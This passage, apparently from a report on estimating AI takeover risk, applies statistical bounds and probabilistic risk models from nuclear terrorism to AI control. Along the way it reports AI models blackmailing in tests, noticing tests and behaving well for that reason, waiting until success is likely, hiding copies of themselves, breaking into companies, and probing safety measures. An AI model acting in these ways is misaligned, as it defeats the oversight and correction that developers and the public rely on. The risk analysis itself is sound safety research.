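Developers sometimes decide such results aren't worth reporting. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5 about tests that tempted the model to commit blackmail and other crimes. Anthropic left out the full results because the model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to reflect how it would behave in a real emergency.

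Testers could also miss a patient AI, even if it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. In earlier work on sabotage, AISI noted that sophisticated models might act only when they are confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this. An AI that follows the waiting rule would pass every test in which its chances of success looked poor.

### What a record without successes can show

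No AI has taken over, so it is tempting to conclude that s must be small. Suppose that people know of n independent attempts, each with the same chance of success s, and that all of them failed. The probability of this is (1 − s)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of s at which such a run of failures would have only a 5 percent chance, so

(1 − s)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − s) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so the bound is approximately

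s = 3/n.

With 100 failures and no successes, s could still be as high as 3 percent. The approximation is a little too cautious for small n. With ten failures it gives 30 percent, but the exact figure is 26 percent.

For takeover attempts, n is zero as far as anyone knows. The 19 actions in AISI's test don't count, because none was aimed at power that people couldn't take back. With n = 0, the formula allows s to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

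The same formula applies to rates of misconduct, for which there are some data. Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in none of its 300 runs, so the upper bound on its attack rate is about 1 percent. The 300 runs consisted of three runs in each of 100 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario always give the same result, only 100 of the runs are independent, and the bound is 3 percent. If the model also recognised 80 of the scenarios as tests (an invented figure) and behaved well for that reason, only the other 20 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound would be about 14 percent.

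The count of attempts also has to be complete. Leaving out failed attempts that nobody noticed makes n too small and the bound on s too high, which errs on the side of caution. Missing a success is much worse, because the bound assumes that there were none. People would presumably notice a finished takeover, but they might not notice an AI that had hidden copies of itself where no one could remove them. Similarly, two of the companies that Claude broke into noticed nothing.

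Searches through old records have the same limitation. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four of the incidents it already knew about, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of 50 percent. The four incidents were also a favorable test, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

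A low bound on s doesn't guarantee a low W either. Suppose people know of 300 failed attempts. They caught nine at the time and found the other 291 later. The bound on s is then about 1 percent. But the 291 silent failures carry no information about W, and nine timely catches without a success are compatible with a W of up to 28 percent.

These bounds all assume that future attempts will be like past ones. Järviniemi and colleagues found that attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and suggest that greater capability may partly explain this. If s is 0.1 percent for one model and 5 percent for its successor, 3,000 failures by the first model would put the bound at 0.1 percent. The successor would still have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in its first ten attempts if nobody stopped it.

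## Models filled with expert estimates: nuclear terrorism and loss of control

When there are no past successes to count, analysts can build a model from experts' probability estimates. They have done this for nuclear terrorism, which resembles AI takeover. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, groups that want one hide their efforts, and a group that fails may try again. The resulting models have drawn detailed criticism, much of which also applies to similar estimates for AI.

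### From an attempt to an attack

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack anywhere in the world. Bunn assumes that two groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one, and that each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one. Together they make 0.6 attempts a year on average, or six in a decade.

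An attempt can take one of four routes.

| Route | Chance that an attempt takes it | Chance that it then succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Transfer from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Adding up the last column gives a 20 percent chance that an attempt gets the group what it wants. If it succeeds, the group has a 40 percent chance of turning what it got into a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating the bomb. The chance that an attempt ends in an attack is therefore 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70, or 5.6 percent.

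The risk per year is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 percent, and the risk over ten years is 29 percent. The ten-year figure comes from the naive formula for repeated attempts, with p = 5.6 percent and n = 6. The yearly formula uses a fractional number of attempts, 0.6, but letting each group either try or not try each year gives almost the same result. Bunn presents the inputs as one plausible set and invites readers who disagree to substitute their own.

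Some of the inputs have a little evidence behind them. Bunn counts three to six known acquisition attempts in the previous fifteen years, which for two groups means a 10 to 20 percent chance per group per year. The model uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Without that allowance, the ten-year risk would be between 11 and 21 percent, so undetected attempts account for about 9 to 18 of the 29 percentage points. (These and the other variations on published figures here are illustrative arithmetic.)

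### What a failed attempt costs

In Bunn's formula, the number of groups stays at two whatever happens. A group that fails or gets caught can carry on with the same chances as before, so the detection probability d doesn't affect the result.

If every failed attempt led to the group's destruction, as under the "one and done" policy with perfect detection of failures, the ten-year risk would be about 11 percent instead of 29. If half of all failures had this result, it would be about 17 percent. Over fifty years, Bunn's formula gives 82 percent, while the version in which every failure destroys the group stays at 11 percent because each group gets only one attempt.

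Bunn's assumption is more reasonable if new groups keep forming. Bunn thinks there were probably no plausible nuclear terrorist groups until the late 1980s, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda began to form. If another group soon replaces each one that governments destroy, the number stays roughly constant and the risk keeps growing. Developers who withdraw a misaligned AI and then train its successor in the same way could be in a similar position, because shutting down one AI would end only that AI's attempts.

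### Estimates a billion times apart

A survey that US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005 appeared to support Bunn's 29 percent. The 85 experts surveyed put the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years at 29.2 percent on average. Bunn describes the match as a coincidence. The survey also covered attacks by governments, although 79 percent of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to attack.

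Respondents' estimates varied widely around the average. Accounts collected in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) give a median of 20 percent, with 62 percent of respondents choosing a figure between 10 and 50 percent. One of those accounts, a *Wall Street Journal* article, argues that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating the risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable.

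Estimates outside the survey differed far more. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found published figures for the annual risk that ranged from one in three billion, from the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, from Graham Allison of Harvard. Bunn cites Allison's estimate as covering a decade, which would make it about 7 percent a year, still about 200 million times Mueller's.

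The decade after Bunn's article passed without a nuclear terrorist attack, but this is only weak evidence against a 29 percent risk, which implies a 71 percent chance of no attack. Someone who had thought 29 percent and 1 percent equally likely to be the true risk would now give the higher figure a probability of 42 percent, down from 50.

Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning a danger people know too little about to give it a meaningful probability. An expert normally estimates the chance of an unusual event by comparing it with similar events whose frequency is known. Downes and Hobbs argue that nothing is similar enough to nuclear terrorism, so even an excellent analyst is guessing. They compare the problem to estimating the chance that hostile aliens will invade the Earth. Stating such a guess as a percentage makes it look scientific but doesn't improve it.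 They also point out that Bunn's figures for the black market rest on just two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, neither of which managed to buy any nuclear material.

This is a good reason to distrust the 29 percent, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on protection, and any decision implies some view of the risk. Bunn argues that the exact figure may not matter much. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as the model assumes, even a 1 percent risk over ten years means an expected loss of $40 billion, which would justify heavy spending. This argument holds for the estimates Bunn cites, which run from 1 to 50 percent per decade, but not for Mueller's, which implies an expected loss of about $1,300 a year.

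Downes and Hobbs would keep the models but use them to break the problem into steps, so that experts can see which step they disagree about and investigate it. For AI takeover, two people with very different estimates of the total risk might find that they agree about s and disagree only about what developers would do after catching an attempt.

### Attackers who respond to the defences

Bunn's model also fixes in advance how likely terrorists are to choose each route. Engineers developed this sort of calculation, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear reactors, where strengthening a valve doesn't make the pump next to it fail more often. But terrorists who see better guards at a nuclear site may turn to the black market instead. Downes and Hobbs note that when airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more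 assassinations, with a similar number of deaths.

The dispute became official after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the method in 2006 to compare the risks from 28 biological agents. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the mathematics, the complexity of the models and the way they represented terrorists' behaviour. In a draft of the report, the Council wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input", meaning that analysts should work out what attackers will do by modelling what they want and know. The draft recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the assessment's deficiencies.

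DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' aims into account. It also objected to the Council's alternative, in which terrorists choose the attack that will do the most damage. DHS argued that terrorists don't know which attack that is, and that even the US government's models can't always predict it.

The most important part of the reply was that officials wanted relative risks, not absolute ones. A model can put options in the right order even if its totals are wrong, as long as the errors affect every option equally. DHS gave the example of a mistake the Council had found in an equation for the number of attacks that terrorists carry out before someone stops them. According to DHS, the mistake did not affect the results because it cancelled out when the assessment expressed each agent's risk as a share of the total. A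 simpler method that DHS ran in parallel also confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. Steven Bennett, DHS's programme manager for the assessment, later co-wrote a broader defence of the approach, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010).

Errors don't always cancel, however. Bunn calculates the effects of two policies. Better counterterrorism, which removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 percent, supposedly lowers the ten-year risk from 29 to 9.4 percent. Better security at nuclear sites lowers it to 14 percent. But the counterterrorism calculation starts from a 3.4 percent chance of success per attempt, when the model's figure is 5.6 percent. With the correct figure, counterterrorism lowers the risk to about 15 percent, which makes it slightly less effective than better security, although the published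 figures show it as clearly more effective.

An attacker who responds to the defences can make a ranking of likely attacks wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker sees the ranking and chooses the middle attack, because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. As a result, the two attacks ranked most likely don't happen.

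The ranking can fail even if the defender keeps it secret. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. A model with fixed probabilities predicts attack B, so it favours protecting B heavily, which would save an average of 540,000 lives in that attack, compared with 480,000 if both were protected lightly.

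Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Protecting B heavily still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting both now saves 576,000. Protecting both has become the better option, even though the defender was right about the chances of both attacks.

An AI that can study its developers' safety measures, or test them without attracting attention, is in much the same position as this attacker. Brown and Cox add that an attacker's chance of success depends on its patience, and the same is true of an AI that can choose when to act. Rankings of safety measures are therefore most useful when the AI can't tell which measures are in place, or can't do much about them.

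### The 12.8 percent estimate

A preprint from June 2026 uses probabilistic risk assessment to estimate a 12.8 percent probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its 90 percent interval, 11.3 to 14.4 percent, is very narrow for an event that has never happened.

The calculation has the same basic form as Bunn's. Each of six threats has a probability of arising and two or three barriers against it, such as monitoring or kill switches. Each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. For example, deception by a misaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of arising, and the three barriers against it fail with probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 percent. The chance that all three fail is 13.5 percent, so this threat contributes 0.20 × 13.5 percent, or 2.7 percent. The table gives the same calculation for all six threats, using the preprint's most likely values.

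| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that every barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deception | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Permanent lock-in of the AI's values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Evasion of shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use by people | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to 12.4 percent before rounding. About a fifth of this comes from people turning an aligned AI into a weapon, which is not a takeover attempt by the AI.

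The interval comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a random value for every input, calculated the total, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each input has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Deception, for instance, has a probability of between 15 and 30 percent, with 20 percent the most likely. The median result was 12.8 percent, a little above 12.4 because several of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. Ninety percent of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

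The inputs allow a much wider range for the total, from about 4 percent with every input at its lowest value to about 30 percent with every input at its highest. The simulation almost never gets close to either extreme because it draws 23 inputs separately, so the high and low values in any one run mostly cancel out.

This cancelling makes sense only if the errors in the inputs are unrelated. If the experts are too optimistic about one barrier, they are probably too optimistic about others. In the extreme case, where all 23 inputs are high or low together, the same ranges and formula give a 90 percent interval of about 6 to 23 percent. The total also falls outside the preprint's interval in its own sensitivity test, where changing only the probabilities of the six threats to their lowest or highest values moves it to 8.2 or 17.9 percent.

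The interval can even shrink without any new information. If an analyst split each threat into four, each with a quarter of the original probability and its own independently drawn inputs, the total would stay the same but the interval would be about half as wide.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

Every run of the simulation uses the same formula, so the interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about the formula. Bunn noted in 2006 that the choice of model usually adds far more uncertainty than the choice of input values. Bunn also decided against a Monte Carlo simulation, partly because nobody knew the distributions of the inputs.

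The formula makes the doubtful assumption that barriers fail independently, which the preprint acknowledges may make its estimate too low. An AI that can deceive its monitors may also have defeated the training meant to keep it correctable. If all the barriers against a threat tended to fail together, so that only the most reliable one mattered, the most likely values would give a total of about 38 percent instead of 12.4 percent.

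The formula also does not account for repeated attempts, because it treats each barrier as being tested only once between now and 2070. If the 13.5 percent chance of getting past all three barriers against deception applies to a single attempt, an AI that can make ten independent attempts without consequences has a 77 percent chance of getting through at least once. The figures make sense only as overall probabilities for the whole period, accounting for every attempt and response, but experts can hardly estimate these without a model of repeated attempts.

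The preprint presents the agreement between its result and other expert estimates as somewhat reassuring. But some agreement was almost inevitable, because its inputs came partly from those same estimates, including Carlsmith's report and surveys of AI researchers. For many inputs, the preprint notes that the source contains no direct figure and that the value is inferred. Carlsmith's own range is about 1 to 40 percent, but the preprint's interval is only three percentage points wide and reflects none of that uncertainty.

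A narrow interval can also surround a number that does not measure what it is reported to measure. The preprint reports an average severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, with a 90 percent interval of 1.75 to 1.96, and concludes that safeguards would limit most of the damage. However, its formula multiplies the severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that step the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the scores of six consequences that can occur together. The reported figure therefore gives no reason to expect a loss of control to be mild.

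The preprint's ranking of safety measures also has problems, although DHS's argument might lead one to trust it more than the total. Of the four groups of barriers tested, techniques for aligning AI had the largest effect, changing the total by about 10.5 percent of its value in either direction. One reason is that the preprint lists these techniques as a barrier against three of the six threats, but lists licensing and access control, which came last, against only one. The comparison left out limits on computing power and model size, which are also listed against three threats. By the same test, they would have changed the total by about 11.5 percent, slightly more than alignment did.
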